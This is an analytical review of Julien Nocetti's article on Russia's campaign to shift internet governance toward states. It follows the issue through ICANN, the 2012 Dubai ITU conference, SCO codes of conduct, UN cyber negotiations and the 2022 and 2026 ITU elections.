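# Julien Nocetti's "Contest and Conquest: Russia and Global Internet Governance"

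## The article and the system of internet governance it describes

*Contest and conquest*, by Julien Nocetti, is a study of Russia's attempt to change who governs the internet. It appeared in January 2015 in *International Affairs*, the journal of the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London (volume 91, number 1, pages 111–130). Nocetti was then a research fellow at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, where he worked from 2009 to 2019. He is still an associate there, and he teaches technology diplomacy at Sciences Po in Paris. According to Ifri, he also advises the French foreign ministry's strategy centre on digital affairs.

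Nocetti defines internet governance, following a 2005 UN summit, as the shared principles, rules, decision procedures and programmes that shape how the internet develops and how people use it. This definition is broad enough to cover both the assignment of addresses and the question of what a government may block.

### Who decides that a domain exists

Nobody runs the internet as a whole, but a few lists have to be the same everywhere. Two machines cannot share one public address without confusion, and a web name has to lead all users to the same place. Engineers call the upkeep of these lists the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016), by NTIA, the telecommunications office of the US Commerce Department, gives the main ones: coordinating the code numbers that internet protocols use, allocating addresses, and processing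 changes to the root zone file. That file, which NTIA compares to a phone book, holds the names and addresses of all top-level domains, such as .com or .fr.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, carries out this work. It did so under contract to the US Commerce Department from 2000 to 2016, which means the US government still had a formal role when Nocetti wrote.

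Most of the internet's core protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body of engineers in which governments have no vote. ICANN does not write them. The IETF's work includes TCP/IP, which moves data between networks, and SMTP, which carries email. Critics in Russia and China call the IETF an American instrument. Nocetti cites a Harvard study by Jonah Force Hill, who counted more than 6,000 IETF technical papers from 1986 to 2012 and found that Chinese engineers had written 4 per cent of them and Russian engineers less than 1.5 per cent. The count does not show whether anyone kept Russian engineers out or they did not try to take part.

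The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting for debate and does not keep lists or write standards. Flonk, Jachtenfuchs and Obendiek (2020), in *Authority conflicts in internet governance*, trace it to a dispute at the 2005 summit in Tunis, where China, Brazil and South Africa, supported by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), wanted governments to take a larger role. European governments also disliked Washington's sole oversight of ICANN, but they worried more about empowering authoritarian states and sided with the United States. The compromise text called policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States" and left the existing bodies in place.

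Unlike these bodies, the ITU is a UN agency whose members are states, each with one vote. Companies and experts may attend and advise, but governments make the decisions and can turn them into treaties.

The creation of .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain, illustrates the contrast. According to the Coordination Center for TLD RU (2010), the non-profit registry for Russian domains, Russia applied on 16 November 2009 and ICANN approved the choice of letters on 21 January 2010. The registry then asked to run the domain. ICANN staff judge such requests mainly on support in the local internet community, the capacity to run the domain stably, and fit with local law. IANA's *Report on the Delegation of the ею (“eu”) domain* (2016) sets out these criteria for a later Cyrillic domain. ICANN's board approved the registry's request on 22 April 2010. Its resolution, recorded in ICANN's *Delegation of Russian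 Federation IDN ccTLD* (2010), notes that Russia is on the international standard list of countries and that the delegation would serve local and global internet communities.

Under the contract, ICANN still had to pass the decision to NTIA, which checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures and then authorised Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file, to make the entry. The new domain went into the root on the night of 12 to 13 May 2010, six months after the application. ICANN's chief executive announced it at the opening of the first Russian Internet Governance Forum, where, by ICANN's account, the Russian communications minister praised the organisation's work.

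Governments other than the United States could only advise in this process. They sit on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, whose advice the board may reject, and no government official may be a voting board member. Defenders of the system call it the multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups take part as equals. Ebert and Maurer (2013), in *Cyberspace and the Rise of the BRICS*, a study of the emerging powers Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called the US leadership role an anomaly within this model. NTIA described its own part as "largely clerical", and Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* reports no recorded case in which it declined to validate an ICANN decision on the root. But no other government had the power to approve changes, and NTIA conceded that its role had long irritated foreign governments.

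Nocetti reports that later in 2010 a group of Russian-speaking countries, supported by China and India, used a sub-meeting of the ITU to propose giving governments a veto over the ICANN board's decisions on names and addresses. Under this intergovernmental process, an applicant with local support and working servers could still fail because governments objected, on any grounds. The proposal came only months after ICANN had given Russia the domain it wanted, so a bad outcome at ICANN seems an unlikely motive, at least in this case. The dispute looks more like one over who makes the final decision.

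US approval is no longer required, but new top-level domains still go through ICANN. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) showed 1,615 applications from 481 applicants on 7 October 2026. Of these applicants, 198 were from North America, 156 from the Asia-Pacific region, 9 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 7 from Africa. These figures give some support to the long-standing complaint that poorer regions have little share in the system. In November, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*, the public could comment on the remaining applications and opponents could file formal objections.

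### The thesis and its two labels

Nocetti argues that Moscow is "crucially involved" in turning internet governance into a political contest, mainly because of "the inextricable interweaving of the Russian Federation's domestic and external affairs". The claim about Russia's effect on the world needs different evidence from the claim about what drives Russia.

Nocetti begins with Russian domestic politics, where the Arab uprisings and the Russian protests of 2011–12 alarmed a leadership that already distrusted online networks, and a series of restrictive laws followed. He then explains that Russian officials see the global network as a disorderly space that states ought to bring under control, and one in which the United States enjoys unfair privileges. Several ministries and security bodies make Russia's policy, and they have their own agendas. Nocetti next turns to diplomacy, first at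 the UN and the ITU and then in regional groups where like-minded governments can coordinate with little outside attention, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security body led by China and Russia. He finishes with Russia's direct talks with the United States. He thinks Russia may lose the initiative to countries like Brazil by treating internet governance so much as a contest with Washington.

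Nocetti's argument depends mostly on the claim that domestic fears shaped Russia's foreign policy, but the dates complicate this claim. He notes that Russia has brought resolutions against "information aggression" to the UN every year since 1998, long before the protests of 2011–12. Fear of unrest can explain why the policy hardened in those years, but it cannot by itself explain where the policy came from. Budnitsky (2020), in *Russia's great power imaginary and pursuit of digital multipolarity*, instead explains the policy through the Russian elite's older view of the country as a great power.

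Nocetti describes the policy as combining two approaches. The intergovernmental approach transfers authority to an international organisation of states so that its rules restrain American power. He takes this idea from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, who studied how other countries respond to American primacy. The sovereigntist approach aims at territorial control, with each state in charge of its own part of the internet. Somewhat confusingly, Nocetti has this approach also work through a body such as the ITU, so the two differ in purpose rather than venue.

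A government veto over ICANN's board would have served both the intergovernmental aim, by subjecting an American-supervised body to the will of other states, and the sovereigntist aim, by letting governments stop domain names that they found threatening at home. In a companion essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Nocetti calls this combination a "double foundation". Each state has sovereign power over the management of the internet at the national level, and governments cooperate internationally while ranking above everyone else.

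A state can also pursue either aim without the other. China needs no treaty to filter content within its borders. India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a UN committee on internet policy without joining the Russian and Chinese programme on information security, a term that in Russian usage covers harmful ideas as well as technical attacks. Nocetti relies on this distinction later in the article, when he divides the five emerging powers into states that favour an intergovernmental approach and states that prefer a strictly sovereigntist one. This division fits awkwardly with his earlier account, in which Russia pursues both at once. Other scholars use "sovereigntist" more broadly. Maurer, in his dissertation, applies it to the whole Russian and Chinese vision, and Flonk and colleagues use it for a camp whose defining features include a preference for intergovernmental bodies.

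### What the footnotes can support

Fourteen of the article's 76 footnotes cite interviews or conversations. Nocetti identifies the speakers only by role: a former deputy minister for telecommunications, staff of the national domain registry, academics, and an expert at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Most of the meetings took place in Moscow between July 2011 and April 2013. Others took place in April 2013 in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany, where an institute of Moscow State University holds an annual forum on information security. He also draws on scholarly literature, official documents and the Russian press, above all the newspaper *Kommersant*.

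Anonymity is normal in work on security policy, and some interviewees would probably not have talked without it. The dates of the interviews and the choice of interviewees matter more. The last interview took place in June 2013, the month Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began, but the article follows events into the autumn of 2014. Nocetti therefore relies on officials' public statements and press reports for the Russian reaction to Snowden and the conflict over Ukraine. His early research does show that Russian officials complained of American supremacy over the network before the leaks, because he heard them do so at Garmisch in April 2013.

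Garmisch is an odd place to collect evidence, though, because by Nocetti's own account the institute behind the forum is one of the channels through which Russia's Security Council, which shapes policy in this area, exercises influence abroad. A conversation there is good evidence of what the Council wanted foreigners to hear, but much weaker evidence of its reasons.

The Russian Internet Governance Forum has the opposite slant. The domain registry organised the first of these forums, and Nocetti counts the non-profit bodies that run the Russian internet among the "doves", who want the state to keep its distance. He attended the fourth forum, in April 2013, and saw participants criticise the government directly. This shows that open criticism was possible in that circle in 2013, but not whether anyone in the Kremlin listened, which Nocetti leaves open.

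Nocetti's claims about disagreement inside the Russian state are unevenly supported. He cites a *Kommersant* report for the claim that the security bodies and the telecommunications ministry differed over the 2012 ITU conference in Dubai, and the claim fits what he heard in Moscow. His more striking claim, that a "deep and largely inter-generational split" over the internet runs through the administration, is based on a single interview, with the expert at the Diplomatic Academy. Some statements have no footnote, including the one that Vladimir Putin several times called the ITU the institution best placed to regulate the internet, which should have been easy to document.

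These sources support the thesis better on Russian thinking than on Russia's effect on the world. To show that Russia was central to the politicisation of internet governance, one would want to compare its influence with that of China, Brazil or the United States, but nearly all of Nocetti's interviews were with Russians about Russia.

Nocetti's most delicate claim is that Russia was eager to fund the ITU's development arm, which helps poorer countries build networks, and to sponsor some developing countries there in return for vocal support of Russian initiatives at the UN. If this is true, some of the support for Russia in these forums was bought, which makes every show of support harder to interpret. The footnote cites one interview with a French official in Paris in November 2011. France opposed Russia in this debate, and the official may well have known about such deals, but may also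 have been repeating rumours or a convenient explanation for Russian successes. Nocetti names no country and gives no sum. The interview also took place a year before the Dubai conference, so it is not evidence of how states came to their positions there. The claim is best treated as a lead, and comparing the ITU's records of contributions with the lists of states that spoke up for Russian proposals might confirm or refute it.

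## Why Russia wants governments in charge

Nocetti traces the hardening of Russian policy to a series of shocks, beginning with the Arab uprisings of 2011. Protesters in Tunisia, Libya and Egypt used Twitter, YouTube and Facebook as their governments fell, and the Kremlin and Russia's law enforcement agencies began to watch closely how such networks helped people mobilise. Mass protests then broke out in Moscow, St Petersburg and other large Russian cities around the parliamentary election of December 2011 and the presidential vote of March 2012. The protesters organised largely online, where people could get around the government's control of television. Alexei Navalny, a lawyer and blogger who ran crowdsourced projects to expose corruption, spread his name for the ruling party, "the party of crooks and thieves", online.

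After Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in May 2012, parliament began to pass restrictions. Nocetti finds one especially revealing, a single register of banned websites that took effect on 1 November 2012. It officially targeted child pornography, the promotion and making of drugs, and the advocacy of suicide. These have little to do with protest, so the case for reading the law as a response to the protests depends on its timing and on what it made possible. Analysts thought internet providers might need deep packet inspection to block the sites. This technology examines traffic as it passes and can identify, reroute or stop it, which would also make it easier to block Skype or a single Facebook group. Nocetti's reading is plausible, but a government with no fear of protest might have passed a similar law.

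Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave supporters of control a better argument. They could now say that Google, Facebook and Twitter endangered Russia's "digital sovereignty", meaning the state's control over the networks, data and content its citizens use. Members of both houses of parliament proposed that companies store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. Others worried about officials who discussed state secrets over Gmail, and the old idea of a national operating system to replace Microsoft Windows came back.

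These demands predate the Snowden leaks, though. Igor Ashmanov, a leading Russian IT businessman, gave a talk on "information sovereignty" in Kyiv on 24 April 2013, six weeks before the first leak. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin claimed that Facebook and Twitter were part of an American campaign against Russia. Nocetti's source for this is a press report from 7 June, two days after the first leak. Nocetti writes only that the scandal "revived" the push for tighter controls.

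Nocetti says that the conflict in Ukraine offered a perfect context to justify projects that already existed. In April 2014 Putin called the internet a "CIA project", while parliament considered stricter rules for bloggers and politicians proposed making internet providers use domain name servers inside Russia. That September the newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that the Security Council would discuss cutting Russia off from the global internet. Later in 2015, in *Russia's 'dictatorship-of-the-law' approach to internet policy*, Nocetti described the stand-off over Ukraine as adding to an already defensive policy. He also wrote that tighter control of the internet often contradicted the government's aim of using information technology to make the economy less dependent on raw materials.

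In this account, Russia's leaders therefore want governments in charge mainly because the uprisings and the protests gave them something to fear. Snowden's disclosures and the events in Ukraine mainly gave them arguments they could use in public.

### Content as threat

Nocetti argues that fear of protest led the Kremlin to campaign over global rules because it believes the West uses digital technology to topple regimes where the opposition is too weak to mobilise people itself. Anyone who believes this will see a protest in Moscow as partly a foreign operation, run over American platforms that Russian law can barely reach. Russia can filter content at home without a treaty, but on this view international rules against hostile content would offer protection that domestic blocking cannot, and would also make that blocking look more legitimate.

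Nocetti sums up this outlook in the slogan "content as threat". The longer phrase in Russian documents is the "threat of the use of content for influence on the socio-humanitarian sphere", which roughly means using information to change how a society thinks and behaves. He adds that Russian officials assume other governments see international politics as they do, and believe that a primary aim of Western powers is to disrupt Russia. He also finds a vaguer, underlying unease about how exposed Russia's national culture is to outside influence.

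This outlook explains the broad Russian sense of "information security". American "cyber security" policy aims mainly to protect technology from disruption, interference and unauthorised access, whereas the Russian experts Nocetti spoke to saw technology as only one part of the subject, and not the most important part. A virus that shuts down a power station would be a threat under both terms, but a popular video accusing the ruling party of theft would be a threat only under the Russian one.

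American and Russian negotiators spent years working on shared definitions. The definitions matter because if "information weapons" include ideas, a treaty banning them could also ban foreign support for a country's opposition, or even foreign news. Nocetti concludes that Russia's proposals on cyber weapons are hard or impossible to separate from its goal of political control at home.

Nocetti's own evidence also shows a more conventional military worry. In official documents, Russia warned of an arms race in information technology, which it believed it was losing, and of foreign intelligence services getting in through global networks. It accused the United States of militarising the internet and pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Nocetti describes the worm as a joint project of the United States and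 Israel. Even a government that did not fear its own citizens could reasonably have wanted limits on such weapons.

### The doves, the security bodies and the ministries

Nocetti describes a Russian elite split roughly into two camps over this outlook. His "doves" saw the internet as a way to modernise the economy and wanted the government to leave it alone. They included the engineers who brought the internet to Russia in the 1990s, IT entrepreneurs, active bloggers, some younger diplomats, and officials who had worked on digital modernisation under Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012. The security camp wanted more monitoring and regulation. It included the Security Council, the Federal Security Service, the interior ministry, the prosecutor general and politicians from United Russia. Groups close to the state, such as the League for a Safer Internet, helped spread its views. By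 the time Nocetti wrote, the security camp had overshadowed the doves.

Nocetti considers the Security Council the most important body on international cyber policy, although the Ministry of Telecommunications was officially responsible for internet governance and the foreign ministry supported it at international meetings. He cites the British expert Andrew Monaghan, who argued that the Council had grown from a consultative body into one that forms policy. Its deputy secretary, Nikolai Klimashin, was the link between the Kremlin, the law enforcement agencies and international organisations until he resigned in December 2013.

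The foreign ministry also expanded its role. In March 2012 it created an ambassador-level post to oversee the political use of information technology and gave it to Andrei Krutskikh. Putin signed a strategy on international information security in August 2013, and Krutskikh became the president's special envoy on the subject in June 2014. These dates fit Nocetti's claim that the issue became more important after the protests.

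Not everyone fit neatly into one of the two camps. Ashmanov might have been expected to be a dove because he was an IT entrepreneur, but he promoted a national search engine, wanted to criminalise anonymous browsing and defended the government's controls. The foreign ministry had younger, more liberal diplomats, but Nocetti says it also engineered the security-driven agenda that Russia took to the 2012 conference in Dubai.

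The split between doves and security bodies may explain Russia's domestic laws better than its diplomacy. For the 2010 proposal to let governments veto ICANN's decisions, Nocetti's footnote cites a newspaper headline that translates as "Telecommunications ministry proposes to de-Americanise the internet". Medvedev was president at the time, and some of the doves worked in that ministry. A headline is thin evidence of who was behind the proposal, and the security bodies may have pushed for it. Still, it suggests that a Russian official could want both a freer internet at home and less American control abroad.

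### An authoritarian regime, a young state or a great power

Nocetti mentions two other explanations in passing. Academics he interviewed in Moscow thought the regime was continuing a century-long habit of silencing dissent in whatever medium people were using. Others have developed this view since. Maréchal (2017), in *Networked Authoritarianism and the Geopolitics of Information*, brings together research on Russia's information controls at home, its policy in global internet governance and its return as a major geopolitical player. This explanation accounts well for Russia's preoccupation with content and its choice of partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It accounts less well for why Brazil and India, which are democracies, also disliked American control of the internet. Its defenders can reply that these countries wanted a share in running the system and did not join Russia's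 campaign against dangerous information.

The other explanation is that Russia is a young state, unsure of its sovereignty and therefore attached to an old-fashioned version of it. Nocetti takes this from Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, who presented a paper in Geneva in May 2013. In his introduction, which the Internet Governance Project published as *Are we in a digital cold war* (2013), Mueller describes how the phrase "cyber cold war" spread after the Dubai conference. He disliked it at first because he thought it encouraged people to militarise the internet, but he came to think the comparison deserved serious examination.

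In his conclusion, Nocetti adopts the young-state view himself. He writes that the conflict is "more centrally" between long-established, cosmopolitan states and newer ones that do not yet feel safe in their sovereignty than between authoritarian and liberal states. This is surprising after an article largely about protest and censorship. He supports it with only a short history, in which Soviet leaders let in previously suppressed information in the 1980s, the 1990s were chaotic, and Putin gradually came to see the spread of the internet as a form of American expansion into the former Soviet Union.

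Estonia is a counterexample. It became independent of the Soviet Union in 1991, the same year the Russian Federation became a separate state, and has at least as much reason to feel insecure, yet it sided with the West. Nocetti mentions that Estonia's president, Toomas Ilves, chaired an ICANN-affiliated panel that was partly a response to Russian and Chinese proposals.

Budnitsky (2022) argues in *A Relational Approach to Digital Sovereignty* that Estonia made its choice because its leaders used technology to join the West and get away from Russia. Estonia set up a mobile phone network with Finnish and Swedish partners in 1990, before it was independent. It later ignored the World Bank's advice to rebuild its supply ties with the East. Its leaders hoped that a reputation for digital innovation would bring Western help in a confrontation with Russia, and they avoided the language of digital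 sovereignty because Russia and China used it.

Nocetti could answer that he was describing a tendency, which one small country does not refute. Estonia was also independent from 1918 to 1940, so it is not simply a new state. A better answer is that insecure states want rules that restrain the country they fear. Russia fears the United States and wants the UN to limit American power, while Estonia fears Russia and wants close ties with the United States. This explains both countries without assuming that either is young.

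Russia's diplomats did not consistently present it as a young state either. Budnitsky found that at an ITU conference in 1992, the Russian delegate described his country as a first-time participant and, immediately afterwards, as one of the union's 20 founders in 1865. More than a third of his delegation had represented the Soviet Union at the previous conference.

Budnitsky uses this episode in his 2020 article to support his great-power explanation. He argues that Russia's elite believes the country has a right to help run the world and wants a "multipolar" order, in which several centres of power work through the UN instead of the United States dominating. He looks for evidence in the 1990s because Putin was not yet in power. Andrei Kozyrev, the foreign minister who wanted Russia to join the liberal West, advocated a multipolar world at the UN in 1992 and wrote in 1994 that Russia was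 "doomed to be a great power". Also in 1994, the communications minister defended each state's sovereign right to manage its own telecommunications.

This is good evidence that the preference for government control is older than Putin's regime, but weaker evidence that the great-power image caused it. Budnitsky notes that several world powers wanted the internet under international rule in the 1990s, so Russia's position may not need a specifically Russian explanation. His material is mostly official speeches and proposals, in which diplomats say what they hope will persuade. The self-image has lasted since Peter the Great, so it also cannot explain why policy became harsher around 2012. Budnitsky himself claims only that the self-image made the policy imaginable and politically possible, and he accepts that the Kremlin also uses information policy to control society at home.

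### Is Nocetti's account only about control?

Budnitsky cites Nocetti's article once, in a list of seven works that treat state security and social control as the main motives for Russia's policy. That description is fair for the article's first part, where Nocetti says domestic factors play a "crucial role" and discusses the protests, then the register and the later laws.

Budnitsky's reading leaves out much of the article. Nocetti also writes at length about Russian resentment of American privileges, and he says that Moscow wanted "an exclusive and direct dialogue of equals" with Washington, which is close to Budnitsky's own point about great-power status. Parts of the article would also fit another of Budnitsky's categories, for scholars who connect Russia's policy to the rise of non-Western powers. But Nocetti invites the narrower reading because he never says how much weight each motive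 should have.

The UN resolutions, the ICANN proposal and Russia's 2009 agreement on information security with its partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation all came before the Moscow protests. Even the code of conduct for states that Russia and three partners sent to the UN in September 2011 came three months before them. The protests therefore could not have influenced the code, although the Arab uprisings might have.

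Nocetti has a partial defence, because he writes that Russia's stance "also" originates in the tensions of 2011–12 and that the Kremlin's concern about the internet was not new. He could also date the fear earlier, since he describes Putin in the 2000s as worried about American influence in neighbouring countries. That might explain the 2009 agreement and the 2010 proposal, but not 1998, when Boris Yeltsin was president and his government was promising the UN more democratic reform.

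A statement on information security that Russia sent the UN in 1999, which Budnitsky found, gives Nocetti more support. In it, Russia defined information security as covering both infrastructure and "information per se". Russia warned that some states might seek a monopoly over information technology and make others dependent on them, which supports Budnitsky. But it also warned that outsiders could manipulate information to undermine a country's political system and erode its traditional values. So "content as threat" was already official policy before Putin became president, and well before social media. Russia may have feared hostile ideas since its campaign at the UN began.

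## How Russia pressed its case at the ITU and the UN, alone and with China

Russia's best chance to put its views into a binding treaty came in Dubai in December 2012, at the ITU's World Conference on International Telecommunications. Governments met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a 1988 treaty mostly about how national telephone networks connect and how their operators pay each other. They disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover the internet.

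### "Equal rights" in Dubai

In November 2012 Russia proposed a new treaty article that would have given ITU member states "equal rights" to manage the internet, including the power to allot, assign and take back names, numbers and addresses. Each state would also have had a sovereign right to regulate the internet within its own territory. The first provision matches the intergovernmental approach Nocetti describes, and the second matches the sovereigntist one. The article would have given governments a treaty claim to ICANN's work without abolishing ICANN.

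Nocetti writes that Russia's position leaked shortly before the conference, and that international pressure forced Moscow to reconsider its most controversial ideas, especially this one. The retreat took longer than he suggests. During the conference, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and a few others drafted a joint text with much the same clause. The website WCITLeaks published it, and the sponsors withdrew it within days.

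Eighty-nine states signed the revised treaty and 55 did not. Nocetti writes that the 89 signed "the controversial ITR amendment" and credits Russia with a key role in proposing it. The treaty had no article giving governments equal rights to manage the internet, though his wording could easily suggest that it did. It did have short articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which opponents feared governments would use to justify filtering content. The Russian clause survived only in a non-binding resolution on the internet that delegates attached to the treaty, which repeated a phrase from the 2005 UN summit about governments' "equal role and responsibility".

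Some governments may have signed for the provisions on roaming prices or the help promised to landlocked countries, so the 89 signatures are an upper limit on support for Russia's programme. Brazil, China and South Africa signed along with Russia, but India did not. The signatories made up less than half of the ITU's membership, according to *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* by Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation. The 1988 version still applied to the other members, so the conference resulted in two versions of the treaty.

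The Dubai conference is still Nocetti's best evidence that Russia helped to politicise internet governance, because Russia proposed the most far-reaching text and then tried again. But Arab governments and China helped with the second attempt, so Russia was not the only cause of the split.

### The partnership with China

Russia and China had already worked together on these questions for several years. In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) signed an agreement on international information security. The threats it lists include information weapons, the abuse of a dominant position in the information space, and the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment. The agreement is binding, unlike anything Russia had achieved on this subject at the UN. Nocetti thinks the SCO's secretive meetings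 give its members a unity they would lack separately, and that their agreements could serve as models for other groups, such as the Gulf Cooperation Council. He gives no example of a group that has copied one.

China and India also backed the 2010 proposal for a government veto over ICANN's decisions. In September 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly an International Code of Conduct for Information Security. States that accepted it would promise not to use networks for hostile acts or spread information weapons. They would also cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability, a category that could cover foreign news reports.

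The code was voluntary, and Nocetti notes that it had no multistakeholder dimension. Its sponsors mentioned private companies mainly as actors for governments to lead. The preamble repeated the 2005 summit's statement that policy authority over the internet is the sovereign right of states. That same month, officials meeting in Yekaterinburg released a draft of a binding Convention on International Information Security. Nocetti counts both documents as Russian successes in 2011. This seems generous, because the General Assembly adopted neither, but he may be right that they offered undecided governments an alternative to the Western model.

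All six SCO members sponsored a revised code in January 2015, the month Nocetti's article appeared. They dropped the term "information weapons" and narrowed the list of material to curb. But they added a promise not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs, and a clause giving all states the same role in governing the internet, an idea that had failed in Dubai about two years earlier. The General Assembly did not adopt this version either. In May 2015 Russia and China signed an agreement that included a promise not to attack each other through computer networks.

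Nocetti often mentions Russia and China together and says little about how they differ. Some of his evidence suggests that China was less hostile to the existing bodies. Chinese engineers had contributed more technical papers to the IETF than Russian engineers had. China is also not on his list of countries that rejected the outcome of the 2014 NETmundial meeting. A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, was the ITU's Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022.

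China had large internet companies and growing influence over technical standards, so it could hope to gain a bigger share of the system from inside. Russia had less to gain that way and put more effort into security treaties. This is an inference from how the two governments behaved. Their joint demands also went well beyond a bigger share when Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping called for equal rights in governing the internet and a larger role for the ITU in a statement of 4 February 2022.

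### Seventeen signatories and the meeting in São Paulo

Nocetti saw limits to this coalition. The five BRICS countries never jointly proposed a code of conduct or a new governing body. Formal proposals came either from India, Brazil and South Africa or from the SCO. After Dubai, Washington regarded India and Brazil as "swing states" because both had long supported multistakeholder rules but also wanted a larger role for government.

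Nocetti also reports that only 17 countries, mostly developing ones, signed the draft resolution on information security that Russia submitted in October 2013. This number is a poor measure of support because the signatories were co-sponsors, and a government can vote for a resolution without sponsoring it. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in December 2013. But its adoption does not show enthusiasm for Russia's larger plans, because the text was mild and mostly continued a study by government experts.

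Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, proposed a new model of internet governance after the Snowden disclosures. At NETmundial, held in São Paulo in April 2014, governments, companies and civil society groups drafted the outcome document together. According to Nocetti, Russia, Cuba and India rejected it. The Russian delegation complained that the document was not internationally binding, that the organisers had changed the rules beforehand, and that they had ignored Russia's contributions. Nocetti concludes that Russia felt uncomfortable in a multistakeholder setting. Russia was not completely isolated, since India also objected, but it had failed to turn anger over American surveillance into support for its own programme.

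Nocetti partly blames Russia's preoccupation with Washington. In June 2013 the two governments agreed on a hotline between the White House cyber coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, and a month later they announced a joint working group. These talks were of little use to countries that cared more about access and development.

### What happened at the UN

The United States itself removed one of Russia's main complaints. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role in managing internet names and addresses, provided that no government or intergovernmental organisation replaced it. Nocetti covers NETmundial, held a month later, but not this announcement. The department's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. Russia's demands did not soften afterwards, which suggests that ending the contract was never enough and that Russia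 may have wanted more than to restrain American power. Moscow could also point out that ICANN was still a Californian corporation under American law.

In December 2015 the General Assembly held a two-day meeting to review the information society summit of 2003 and 2005. It adopted the outcome without a vote. Like the Tunis text of 2005, the outcome was a compromise. It renewed the Internet Governance Forum for ten years, which pleased supporters of the multistakeholder model, and recognised a leading role for governments in cybersecurity matters that affect national security, which Russia could welcome.

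The next review ended in December 2025 and went further against Russia. Gahnberg (2026), in *From Commitments to Practice*, reports that governments reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the forum permanent. He works for the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports this model, and warns that governments have not yet put these commitments into practice.

Russia did much better in negotiations on security. In December 2018 the General Assembly voted 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions, for Russia's proposal to create a working group on state behaviour in cyberspace, open to all UN members. Until then, small groups of government experts had done most of this work. The United States voted against the resolution and sponsored a separate expert group, but also took part in the working group. A second working group followed in 2021, and in July 2025 its members agreed by consensus to replace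 it with a permanent mechanism.

Russia therefore got the forum it wanted but not the treaty. The norms states have agreed on there are voluntary, and Western governments have resisted replacing them with a treaty. When Russia circulated a concept for one in 2023, only a handful of allied states sponsored it.

The UN cybercrime convention is Russia's largest success, because it is a treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly approved Russia's proposal to negotiate it by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Many Western governments were opposed because they already had the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia had refused to join, but they still took part in the negotiations. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and many European countries. The United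 States did not sign at the ceremony.

The convention's final text is much narrower than Russia's draft, which included extremism and incitement to subversive activities. It mainly covers offences such as hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material. But governments may also request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, and human rights groups fear that authoritarian governments will use this against critics abroad. Whether the convention serves Russia's domestic aims depends largely on how governments handle these requests.

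### Defeats at the ITU

When Nocetti wrote, the ITU seemed sympathetic to Russia. Hamadoun Touré, its Secretary-General until 2014, had studied in the Soviet Union, spoke Russian and, by Nocetti's account, vocally supported Russia's policies. In 2022 Russia tried to win the post for its own candidate. Sherman (2022), in *Russia's War for Control of Global Internet Governance*, examines that campaign as part of Moscow's effort to move authority over the internet to the ITU.

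Seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States beat Russia's candidate, Rashid Ismailov, by 139 votes to 25. Russia also lost its seat on the Council, which runs the ITU between its four-yearly conferences, and failed to win one on the Radio Regulations Board, which handles disputes over radio frequencies. According to *Без выигрыша* (2026), a report in the Russian telecommunications publication ComNews, Moscow had held the Council seat since 1947.

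The full count in ITU's *Elecciones* does not support reading the 2022 results as a rejection of government control. China won a contested Council seat with 135 votes and Saudi Arabia won one with 143. Russia got 73 votes for the Council, almost three times as many as its candidate for Secretary-General. Global Partners Digital notes that Bogdan-Martin was also a strong candidate, with support in developing countries from her years in the ITU's development arm.

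Russia tried to recover both seats in Doha on 16 November 2026. Diplomats thought its chances had improved. One told the Reuters journalist Farge (2026), in *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation by getting posts at UN*, that the UN system had "Ukraine fatigue". The results hardly changed:

| Russia's result | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | 25 votes, against 139 for the winner | no candidate |
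| Council | 73 votes, no seat | 72 votes, no seat |
| Radio Regulations Board | 57 votes, no seat | 58 votes, no seat |

The 2026 Council figure comes from EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). In the Board election, the candidates from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan won with 111 and 70 votes respectively. Kazakhstan belongs to the SCO and sponsored the revised code of conduct, so at least one winner came from a government close to Russia on these issues. Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

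The diplomats who expected a recovery had pointed to states that no longer wanted to oppose Russia openly. But the ITU elects its officers by secret ballot, so this reluctance was unlikely to affect the vote. The war is the most likely explanation for the defeat. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) lists similar failures at the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 and the World Health Organization in 2025, where internet policy was not the issue.

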